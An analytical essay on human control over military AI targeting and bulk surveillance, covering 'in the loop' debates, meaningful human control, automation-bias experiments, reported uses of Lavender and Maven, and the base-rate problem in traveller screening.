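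Both defences turn on how much the outer decision settles. Suppose a commander authorises drones to attack any armoured vehicle in one square of the map. Vehicles that the software takes for armoured enter the square at a rate of r per hour, and a share q of them are really something else, such as tractors. If the order lasts T hours and the drones attack every match, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

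E = r × T × q

With invented figures of two matches an hour and one in ten mistaken, an order lasting half an hour gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 wrongful attacks, and an order lasting thirty days gives 2 × 720 × 0.1 = 144. The two orders differ only in how long they last, and in both a person chose the class of target. Before giving the half-hour order, the commander can look at the square and know roughly what is in it. No reconnaissance can show what will enter the square over the next thirty days, so it would be odd to describe an attack on the 144th tractor as an extension of the commander's will.

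A wide loop therefore excludes nothing unless someone also limits what the outer decision may leave open. Carey limits T with expiry times and tries to limit q with risk classes for the cells. He admits that the hard part is getting the designations right and keeping them right as the battle moves. A cell that was empty at noon may hold a column of refugees at one o'clock, and a jammed drone flying on an old map can detect that change only with its own sensors.

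### DiNapoli's four premises

Chapa's swarm and the play-calling pilot are evidence in a larger argument. DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop, for four reasons:

1. Nobody can reliably delimit the loop.
2. The phrase sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement.
3. It hides the choices that people made earlier, in design and testing.
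4. It defines people by their position relative to a machine.

He would replace the label with "meaningful human control", at least for targeting. The complaint about quality is correct, since an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as being in the loop. The complaint about earlier choices is also correct, as the case of the Patriot's programmers showed. Both are reasons to add detail to the label. The other two complaints are objections to the label itself.

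Whether a human is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop is drawn around, and the answer is definite once that process is specified. DiNapoli's example of a loop that nobody can delimit is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. If the process includes switching the system on and steering, the driver is in the loop. If it is only the management of speed and distance, the driver who watches is on the loop. DiNapoli infers "a high degree of subjectivity", but the answers differ because they concern different processes. Similarly, a passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither speed is subjective.

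His argument about general-purpose AI is better. An engineer can list a cruise control's decisions in advance because each one has its own piece of software. Nobody can make such a list for an uncrewed jet that sets its own intermediate tasks, so nobody can say beforehand which of those tasks will have the pilot in the loop. One solution is to specify only the final physical act (any release of a weapon). This works for an armed jet, but less well for software that ranks targets, where the influential step may be a change in the order of a list, which nobody thinks of as an act.

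Providence gives a fuller statement of this premise about people's position relative to a machine. The essay argues that defining the human's role by the machine's control loop suggests that the machine's task comes first and the person is then fitted in. Because war is a human endeavour, it says, planners should first define the human task and then ask where a machine can help. The point about language is only half right. It fits the thermostat, but Boyd's OODA loop began as a description of a fighter pilot, so a machine that takes over one of its four steps is entering a human's loop. Speakers often don't make clear which kind of loop they mean.

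It is stronger as a point about design. Engineers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person may create a job that no one can do well, such as watching a screen for four hours in order to act within eight seconds. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three law professors whom DiNapoli quotes, describe a "slap a human in it" approach. But an engineering team can take or abandon this approach whether it uses the word "loop" or calls its system human-centred.

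Even if all four premises were true, DiNapoli would still need to show that the replacement has fewer of these faults, or none. He defines control of a system as meaningful, in general, if a human can "understand and shape its outcomes". The replacement is an improvement on two points, because the requirement to understand deals with quality and he explicitly counts design and testing as places where people exercise control.

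Meaningful human control, the proposed replacement for the loop, has the same boundary problem. Roff and Moyes (2021) list "Meaningful human control over what?" among the questions that negotiators have yet to settle, and ask whether the concept applies to the technology itself or to the wider situation of its use. DiNapoli applies it to the system as a whole. He says that a person who can't control the popping of each kernel of popcorn can still stop the microwave, and that someone may likewise control a swarm without controlling each drone. This choice is defensible, but a critic who cares about the single strike will draw the boundary elsewhere, as with the loop. The replacement also still describes people by their relation to the machine they control.

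He then has to return to the old distinctions. He says people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators integrated into the system (which he calls roughly equivalent to a human in the loop) or as supervisors (on the loop), and that less involvement in one role calls for more in another. He doesn't say how much more, such as how many hours of testing would make up for a missing abort button. He reports that the ICRC is not certain that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation.

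His argument does support the narrower conclusion that the phrase is no good as a standard for approving weapons. DiNapoli allows that it may have some use for "solitary, isolated, and defined" decision cycles. Separately, an essayist in *Providence* has heard Pentagon officials repeatedly assure audiences that department policy always keeps a human in the loop. No such policy has ever existed except for nuclear weapons. This seems a better reason for officials to avoid the phrase than any of the four, because it concerns a false statement rather than an awkward metaphor.

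### Naming the decision

The nuclear exception names the decision it applies to, which makes arguments about its scope more specific but has not ended them. Like the later White House framework, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. This clearly covers the order to launch. It is less clear whether it covers software that sorts satellite warnings before an officer sees them, since someone would have to decide whether that step is "critical to informing" the president.

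Once the decision is named, an engineer can also tell from "in the loop" or "on the loop" whether the weapon should hold its fire when the radio link fails, which "under meaningful human control" does not specify.

Marra and McNeil complained in *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), more than a decade before DiNapoli, that "in" and "out" were too crude, but they kept the idea of the loop and refined it. They point out that a drone completes dozens or thousands of loops in one mission, each for a different task. Each loop can be described by how often the machine needs an operator, how well it copes with surroundings its designers did not foresee, and how far it may change its plan without an operator's approval. In their example, a robot called Hal meets a boulder on a road. One version stops and waits for permission to go round it, another goes round unless the operator vetoes the move, and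 a third may remove whatever is in its way.

The answers can differ at each of Boyd's four steps, and Marra and McNeil want the rules to differ accordingly. A drone might move through empty space by itself but need a human's approval for every shot, even if it could shoot without one. If a first scan suggested that children might be present, the rules could require the drone to observe for longer before anyone decides. The right rule depends on its purpose. Lawmakers who want accuracy might require a high level of confidence before any attack. Those who want accountability might require a human signature, or might let the machine decide to kill as long as a named person answers for its errors.

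Their scheme has weak points, some of which they admit. The four steps overlap in time, so a rule for one may also affect the next. How often people act is also a poor guide on its own, because one order may cover a single shot or a month of them, and someone who approves 200 targets an hour is acting very often.

More labels don't help much either. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, lists six, including "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. It defines "in the loop" as human input at every stage, but applies the term to the launch of an AMRAAM, which has no human input after release. The card is consistent only if the loop ends at the launch. It sensibly warns that any such label can mislead until the speaker defines the loop.

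A description avoids most of this if it states who may approve or stop which action, by when, and on what information. The words "approve" and "stop" replace "in the loop" and "on the loop" respectively. In the table, the entry on the uncrewed jet is invented, and the last row follows Carey's proposal.

| Action | Who may approve or stop it | By when | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching an AMRAAM | The pilot may approve it | Before release | The fighter's radar and other means of identifying the track |
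| Steering the AMRAAM in its final approach | Nobody | No opportunity | None |
| An uncrewed jet leaving its play to fire at a threat | The fighter pilot may stop it | Within 5 seconds of a warning | One symbol on a cockpit display |
| Drone attacks inside one map cell | The commander may approve the cell, the class of target and the time window | Before the drones take off | Intelligence on who is in the cell |

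An official who has to fill in such a row can't easily use the phrase to avoid specifics. Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who said that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". These statements can be consistent if the minister had two decisions in mind, such as which operating mode to use and whether to fire a particular shot, though Carey treats them as a contradiction. But then taking the human out is also an action that needs its own row, and the minister would have to say who may approve it, how late in a battle, and on what basis.

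## When approving a target amounts to controlling the attack

A table can show who approves an attack without showing whether that person controls it. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that campaigns on the law of weapons, described an extreme case in which a person is "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer", with no clear awareness of what is going on. If the indication is a light, and the person presses the button whenever it comes on, there is a human in the loop because no missile leaves without that press. But the missiles would go to the same places if the computer launched them automatically.

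A person has nominal control if they have the formal power to approve or stop an action, whether or not they can use it well. A person with effective control has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. One can derive these four conditions by asking what someone whose job is to press a button would need in order to have effective control.

If the person had ten minutes before each press instead of one second, they would have time to think, but they would still see only a light. They also need information that is independent of the computer's. Suppose the screen shows the video that the software analysed, with a red box round a lorry and the words "rocket launcher". The person can check that the box contains a lorry. But if the software has mistaken a drilling rig for a launcher because the image is blurred, the same image will probably mislead the person too.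 A view from a second aircraft or a call to a nearby unit might reveal the mistake.

The person approving targets must be competent, because extra information is useless to someone who can't interpret it or doesn't know when the software tends to fail. A competent person who spots a mistake must also be able to refuse without being punished. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that some targeting interfaces set high quotas and use a points system to reward battalions with more weapons and resources. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on AI weapons, doesn't name the armies that use these interfaces. A battalion that refuses a target loses out on equipment but may face no penalty for approving a wrong one, so an operator will refuse only when nearly certain that the target is wrong.

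If even one of the four conditions is missing, approving a target may not amount to controlling the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a minute to decide and the authority to wait, but they saw no reason on the screen to do so.

### Meaningful human control

In April 2013, Article 36 began to argue that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its argument rests on the premises that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who only presses a button on cue doesn't exercise meaningful control. These premises rule out both cases but leave the degree of control required to negotiation.

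The term spread quickly among governments. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) reports that at least nine states spoke of human control at the first CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, and at least 27 a year later. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Filling the Empty Box* that the phrase appeals because it is easy to understand, ambiguous enough to attract governments that disagree, and useful for avoiding the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

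Attempts to make it more precise differ in what they specify. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic that co-wrote the 2012 report, argue that humans should control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, not just the operation as a whole. Their reasons are that whether someone is a legitimate target can depend on cues such as tone of voice or body language, and that commanders have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage case by case. They specify which decision humans should control, but not how much time or information the person making it needs.

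Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a human should act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, be someone the law can hold responsible, and be the moral agent who decides about another person's life. To fill these roles, the operator needs access to the system's sources in a form that people can absorb, and an explanation of why the system proposes a target. In 2019, the two admitted that nobody could yet provide good enough explanations for the more advanced learning systems.

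They also propose how much human control each use requires, on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level a human finds and selects the target and starts the attack, and at the second a human chooses among targets that a program suggests. These two levels would be the legal default. At the third the program selects the target and the human only approves it. States could agree to allow this where humans had already chosen the target during planning and the operator only had to confirm that nothing had changed. At the fourth a human can veto the attack, which might be enough for a purely defensive system such as Iron Dome, and at the fifth the weapon acts alone once activated. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm would require control closer to the first two levels.

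The proposal is usable and explains why approving a single suggestion deserves more suspicion than choosing among several. But a tired officer can choose from three suggestions as thoughtlessly as he or she can approve one, so the levels work only if the demands about information and training are also met.

The usual objection to meaningful human control is that "meaningful" is as vague as "in the loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box" before trying to give it content. Two governments can sign the same sentence when one means a ten-second check and the other an hour's deliberation. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* treats the form and nature of the necessary control as the best starting point for discussion. The organisation thereby more or less concedes that the phrase leaves that control undefined.

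A better defence is that law often works with vague words. Lawyers judge whether civilian harm was excessive by asking what a reasonable commander would have done, and nobody has put a number on "reasonable". But that word has a long history of cases and manuals behind it, and "meaningful" has very little. For now, one can usually tell whether a human is in the loop for a given decision, but not whether that makes any difference. It is clear why meaningful human control matters, but hard to tell whether a given decision was under it. The four conditions help because investigators can check them by measuring the seconds per decision, listing the sources a reviewer consulted, testing reviewers on known mistakes, and finding out what happened to those who refused.

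### How often people follow wrong advice

Even a person with all four may accept the computer's answer without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It produces errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when one should take it, and it can be just as deadly. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

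*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It involved 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. In five practice rounds, they learned immediately whether they were right. In ten further rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

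In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after giving their answer. The researchers told them it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised both descriptions and whether the advice was correct. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In a control condition, they got no advice and their first answer stood.

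Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The predicted probability of changing was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think novices distrust the technology, people with a little knowledge overrate it, and people with a lot know when to doubt it. Participants were also about three percentage points more likely to change their answer in harder rounds.

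The curve fits the theory, but its upper end is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. With no time limit and nothing hidden, the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5. It is sensible for people who can't tell the aircraft apart to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence of how people act without competence than of competent people giving up their judgment.

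In a military follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who scored 77 percent in practice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and who had scored 52 percent. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for practice score, age, sex and views of AI, the researchers predict that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of civilians would follow it.

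The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still going on (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

By the study's count, both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their first answers.

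The study is good evidence that future officers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence about officers on duty. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus and spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, with no commander waiting for targets. The study did not test for errors of omission, and the civilians had answered three years before the cadets.

Two other differences suggest that the bias may be stronger in practice. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had an independent opinion to compare it with, whereas an analyst who reviews a list of nominations sees the machine's answer first. Advice in the experiment was also often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this sort when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so the bias may be stronger among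 analysts who review the output of a system that is right nine times in ten.

### Twenty seconds for a name

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected fighters in Gaza. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. They also said that a manual check of a sample found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that the army then approved its use in bulk. According to Abraham, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man.

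The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, the reviewers were in the loop but had hardly any effective control. Lack of time was the most obvious problem, and the table shows how much work longer reviews would have required. Its figures are based on an analyst working eight hours a day for thirty days.

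| Review of each name | Total for 37,000 names | Analysts needed to finish in thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | About 3,080 hours | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | About 77 |

At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve the entire list in under a month. Spending half an hour on each name would take ninety times as long, but 77 analysts could finish in about a month, and that is not an impossible number for a national army. Short reviews on this scale therefore result from choices about staffing and pace as much as from the technology.

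If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The reviewers' lack of information was a bigger problem than their lack of time. Checking a person's sex catches a mistake only if the machine has marked a woman. Even a half-hour check of sex alone wouldn't catch a man who was marked because he shares a fighter's name or has a fighter's old phone.

One can put a number on what a review contributes. Let e be the share of wrong names on the list, c the share of those wrong names that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct names that they reject by mistake. The share of wrong names among those they approve is then

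e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If reviewers reject wrong and correct names at the same rate (c = f), the share of wrong names stays at e. For example, if 10 percent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 20 percent of both the wrong and the correct names, the shorter list is still 10 percent wrong. If they reject 60 percent of the wrong names and 20 percent of the correct ones, the share falls to about 5 percent. So an army can't show that its officers control anything by publishing how many nominations they reject. It would have to add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the officers catch.

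In a footnote that relies on Washington Post reporting from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues call the report that analysts spent only seconds on each name "likely incorrect". They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the decisive humans were the commanders who set the threshold, not the analysts who worked through the results. But both accounts could be true, because accepting a lower confidence level produces a longer list, which leaves less time for each name.

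Approving a name also did not amount to approving a strike, because somebody still had to find the person, choose a time and estimate who else would be there. Whether a reviewer spends 20 seconds or 30 minutes on a name, they cannot know who will be in the house on the day of the strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept mere approval for a strike on a target that people had selected in advance. If a program drew up the list, that exception does not apply, because the later officer has no human judgment from the planning stage to confirm.

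### Maven in the war with Iran

The Israeli dispute is about whether software marked people at all. American officials have been more open about using AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video in March that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. He also said humans remained responsible for decisions on force, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

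The main tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir and named after Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI programme. It combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in which Maven identified possible targets and moved them into a "workflow" for commanders. Staff had previously done this by hand across eight or nine systems. Several people familiar with the operations also told Lyngaas that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, flagged potential targets in Iran.

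Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". His statements are compatible with everything Stanley and the unnamed sources say, since a commander can approve a target that software proposed. They establish nominal control, but do not show how long the reviewers had, what they could see apart from Maven's own output, or how often they rejected a target.

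The best-known figure about the pace of the war is a thousand strikes in 24 hours. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence, calls it widely cited and works out that it leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. According to Hehir, the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, which is the same rate. But the 86 seconds are only the length of a day divided by a thousand. They would be the review time if one person had taken every decision, one after another. If targets arrive at a rate of r per hour and each gets a review of t hours, the number of people reviewing at any moment is

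r × t

The tempo alone doesn't prove that anybody rushed. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, so 21 people on duty at all times could spend half an hour reviewing each one. The planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war.

Staffing is a better reason for concern. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If each cell handled a thousand targets a day and its members worked eight hours, the large cell would have 16 hours of human work for each target and the small one just under ten minutes. Much of the difference would be copying and searching that could be cut without harm. Some of it would be people looking at the same target separately, and one of them might know something that is not in the system. The number of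 people who worked on the Iranian targets is not public.

Questions about both speed and staffing arose after an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, in the opening hours of the war. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. *Question for Hegseth* (2026), an article in the left-wing American outlet Common Dreams, gives a toll of at least 175 people, mostly children. It cites a March New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking an adjacent Iranian base that the building had once been part of.

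It has not been publicly established whether AI played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, so it would be wrong to cite the strike as a case of a machine choosing a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Hehir, a critic of these systems, writes that the strike "has been blamed primarily on human error".

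The preliminary finding suggests that the review lacked current information. If the records still showed the building as part of the base, a reviewer with plenty of time, good training and full authority would have approved the target from those records. Recent images of children in the yard might have stopped the strike, but only if somebody had looked for them. This holds whether the target came from Maven or from a folder that an analyst compiled years earlier. Software makes the problem worse if it passes on an old entry faster than anyone can check it against current information, and better if it flags the entry as old.

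Congress returned to the subject on 16 September, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Four of the five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the Institute for Innovative Governance. The fifth was Joseph Chapa, now at the University of Massachusetts Boston, who had described the swarm that fits all three positions. Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The warning follows from the difference between nominal and effective control. Showing that it came true in Iran would require data on review times and rejections, which the Pentagon has not made public.

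### Whether the human check is worth keeping

Some people who know the weaknesses of human review draw the opposite conclusion from the campaigners. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and an operator sees one. The operator can judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, Santoro says, engineers can put them into a model. And if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect a frightened person with a few seconds to do better.

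He wants the people who answer for doctrine and law to set the balance between missed threats and dead civilians in advance. Operators would watch the system for signs of general failure and no longer second-guess individual attacks.

Human targeting has a poor enough record to make this worth considering. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after crews had followed a white car for about eight hours. Nobody had rushed them in the way Lavender's reviewers describe. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts his own mistake from 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. All three sources were wrong, perhaps because men who have just heard that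 the enemy is closing in are more likely to see him. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. He still opposes letting it decide in close combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

Santoro's argument is strongest where he rejects relying on an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Such an operator lacks two of the four conditions. The argument doesn't apply to a reviewer who meets both. It also overlooks that a person faced with something new can wait or ask somebody, which a model does only if its designers have provided for it. His monitors would probably miss an error like the one at Minab, because one outdated entry among thousands causes no drift in the pattern of attacks, and the system would be working normally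 when it proposed the school as a target.

The essay in War on the Rocks takes a middle position, arguing that armed forces cannot keep their present reviews at the new tempo but could use AI to improve them, for instance by having a second system constantly challenge the first one's recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The second system might supply some of the independence that a lone reviewer lacks, provided it doesn't draw on the same records as the first. People would still make the judgments that no rule settles. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. The policy adviser's answer may depend on, for example, whether there are secret ceasefire talks with the commander the software has found.

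Even if machine aid makes each attack more accurate, it may not reduce the number of civilians killed, depending on how the armed forces use the time they save. Suppose that slow human targeting produces 100 attacks a day, 6 percent of them on the wrong target, and that software cuts the error rate to 2 percent but raises the number of attacks to 1,000. Attacks on the wrong target rise from 6 a day to 20. A defender of the software can answer that a faster campaign may end sooner, or that nearly all of the 900 extra attacks hit legitimate targets that somebody would have attacked eventually. Laboratory accuracy tests cannot settle either claim, because both depend on the particular war.

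Deciding them also requires records of which strikes involved the software. Hehir writes that the Pentagon, when pressed about AI-enabled strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it was not possible to determine whether its forces had used AI. According to MeriTalk, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to document how it selects targets and reaches its decisions, so that investigators could review an attack afterwards.

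## Human review in mass surveillance and security screening

People whose messages an intelligence agency copies, searches and deletes usually never find out, whereas an air strike leaves evidence that it took place. It is also less obvious in surveillance than in an air strike which act needs a human's approval. A surveillance system may collect a message, search it, flag it, show it to an analyst and lead an officer to detain the sender, and a person can be involved at any of these stages.

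Armed forces usually present the human as the safeguard, but governments sometimes defend surveillance on the basis that no human is involved. They argue that nobody's privacy suffers much if a computer scans a million emails and deletes them unread. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an intrusion.

### Four stages of bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ copied the traffic on whole communication links and searched the copies afterwards. The British government said it had no alternative. Messages travel in packets that take unpredictable routes, so catching even a small part of a foreign suspect's communications means copying everything on several links.

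The judges treated bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages, each more intrusive than the last. They cautioned that agencies may not keep the stages separate or follow them in order. The last column of the table applies the do-nothing test to a single message.

| Stage | What happens | Human position for one message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interception and first retention | Computers copy the traffic on chosen links, including data about who contacted whom, and may filter some of it out | Out of the loop |
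| 2. Searching | Computers apply selectors, such as an email address, or more complex queries | Out of the loop for each match, though a person chose the selector |
| 3. Examination | An analyst opens the selected material for the first time | In the loop, since nobody reads it unless an analyst opens it |
| 4. Keeping and using the result | The agency writes a report and may share it with other services or foreign governments | In the loop for the report, though the data may stay in storage by default |

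Under the British rules, an analyst who added a selector had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu and explain in free text why the search was necessary and proportionate. Analysts could open only material that the searches had placed on an index, and they had to justify opening it. The commissioner who supervised them wrote in 2016 that the quality of their explanations impressed him.

The Court still found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A government minister approved the warrants, but the judges wanted someone independent of the executive to do so. Warrant applications did not have to name the categories of selectors, and nobody had to approve selectors tied to an identifiable person before they were used. The certificate that limited what analysts could read was too general to restrict them much.

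Most of these faults occurred before stage 3, where the human is in the loop. The choice of links and selectors had determined what was on the index before an analyst chose what to open, much as a threshold determines which alerts an officer sees. The judges accepted that states may run bulk interception if the safeguards are adequate. They ruled on the law as it stood in November 2017, which Britain has since replaced.

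The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the judges for no longer treating access to the data as a separate interference. A separate interference needs its own justification. If access is only a later stage of a single interference, strict rules at another stage may make up for lax rules on access.

### The argument that unread data harms nobody

The general argument for keeping humans out goes as follows:

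1. Surveillance intrudes on a person's privacy when somebody learns something about that person.
2. A computer that copies, stores or searches a message does not learn anything in the sense that matters for privacy.
3. Until an analyst opens the message, only computers have handled it.
4. So there is no intrusion before that point, and rules against intrusion need not apply.

The British government defended a weaker version. It accepted that GCHQ had interfered with the applicants' rights, but argued that the interference became meaningful only once a message was on the index from which analysts could choose, or an analyst examined it. It said the effect on the sender was minimal at most if a computer discarded the copy almost at once or held it for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data.

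The US Defense Department's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), which limited what military intelligence could do with information about Americans, once contained a stronger version. Information was "collected" only when an employee had received it for official use, and data acquired electronically only when it had been "processed into intelligible form". "Retention" covered only information that could be retrieved by a person's name or other identifying data. On a literal reading, an agency could store huge numbers of raw recordings of Americans' calls without having collected or retained anything. A training text that The Intercept (2014) published explained collection as "gathering, plus" an act that showed an intention to use or keep the information.

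The defence analyst John Pike, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, thought this might let the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, run speech-recognition software over Americans' calls to look for the patterns of terrorist cells. That is debatable, because software that turns speech into text has arguably processed it into intelligible form, even if nobody reads the text. Pike himself wondered why the NSA had not used the argument. His remark is evidence of a gap in the wording, but it doesn't show that the agency exploited it.

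In 2016 the Department of Defense changed its definition of collection. Information now counts as collected "upon receipt", so the protections apply at once, according to the department's *Fact Sheet* (2016). The old rule was flawed because it let agencies hold information indefinitely as long as nobody analysed it, according to C4ISRNET's *4 major changes coming to DoD intel policy* (2016).

The new time limit starts sooner but is longer. Under the old rules, an agency had 90 days after collection to decide whether it could keep information permanently. It now has up to five years for information it collected intentionally, and up to 25 years for an American's data it picked up by accident while targeting somebody it believed to be abroad. The change helps Americans whose emails would have sat unread indefinitely under the old rules, but not those whose emails an analyst would have opened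 on the first day. A classified annex on signals intelligence also remained in effect, so the public manual does not contain all of the NSA's rules.

Premise 2 is the least convincing. The applicants in the British case replied that the data resembled a "well organised and indexed library", and that electronic processing can be highly intrusive without anybody viewing the data. A phone's contacts with the network, for example, are enough to reconstruct its owner's movements. Suppose a computer infers from such records that a visa applicant visits a cancer clinic, and it then moves the application to a slower queue. No official has learned about the illness, but the applicant still waits longer because of it. This also counts against premise 1, since people can suffer from the use of their private information even if nobody else learns it.

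Until April 2017, the NSA collected messages that merely mentioned a target's selector, such as an email between two other people with the target's address in the text. To find these messages, its computers had to search the content of passing traffic. The agency collected the two correspondents' email because of what they had written, before any analyst had taken an interest in them.

A second objection is that when an agency keeps data about people, their privacy depends on everyone who will ever have access to the data. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which intervened in the case, warned that bulk interception could have a "chilling effect" on what people say and whom they meet. People need only believe that somebody might look at their data for this to happen. The European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing data about private life is an interference, even if the data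 are in a code that only a computer and a few specialists can read.

The argument is stronger when the data are actually discarded. The judges agreed that intercepting data and immediately discarding them was not a "particularly significant" interference. Limiting how many people can read the data also has practical value, because anyone with access can leak a file or look up a former spouse.

It therefore makes sense to keep people out of the loop for most reading and put them in the loop before anything happens to the person concerned. But these two protections conflict when the software flags someone, because a reviewer has to read the file to find out whether the flag is wrong. The more false alarms there are, the more innocent people have their records read by a reviewer.

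### Fifty million travellers

An invented example shows how many. Suppose an agency screens 50 million travellers a year, 500 of whom are real suspects. Its software flags 99 percent of the suspects and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else:

true alerts = 500 × 0.99 = 495

false alerts = 49,999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 50,000

The software wrongly flags only one innocent traveller in a thousand, but fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct because innocent travellers outnumber suspects by about 100,000 to one. When the share of suspects among travellers, called the base rate, is this low, detecting more suspects barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Flagging all 500 suspects would add only five true alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.001 percent.

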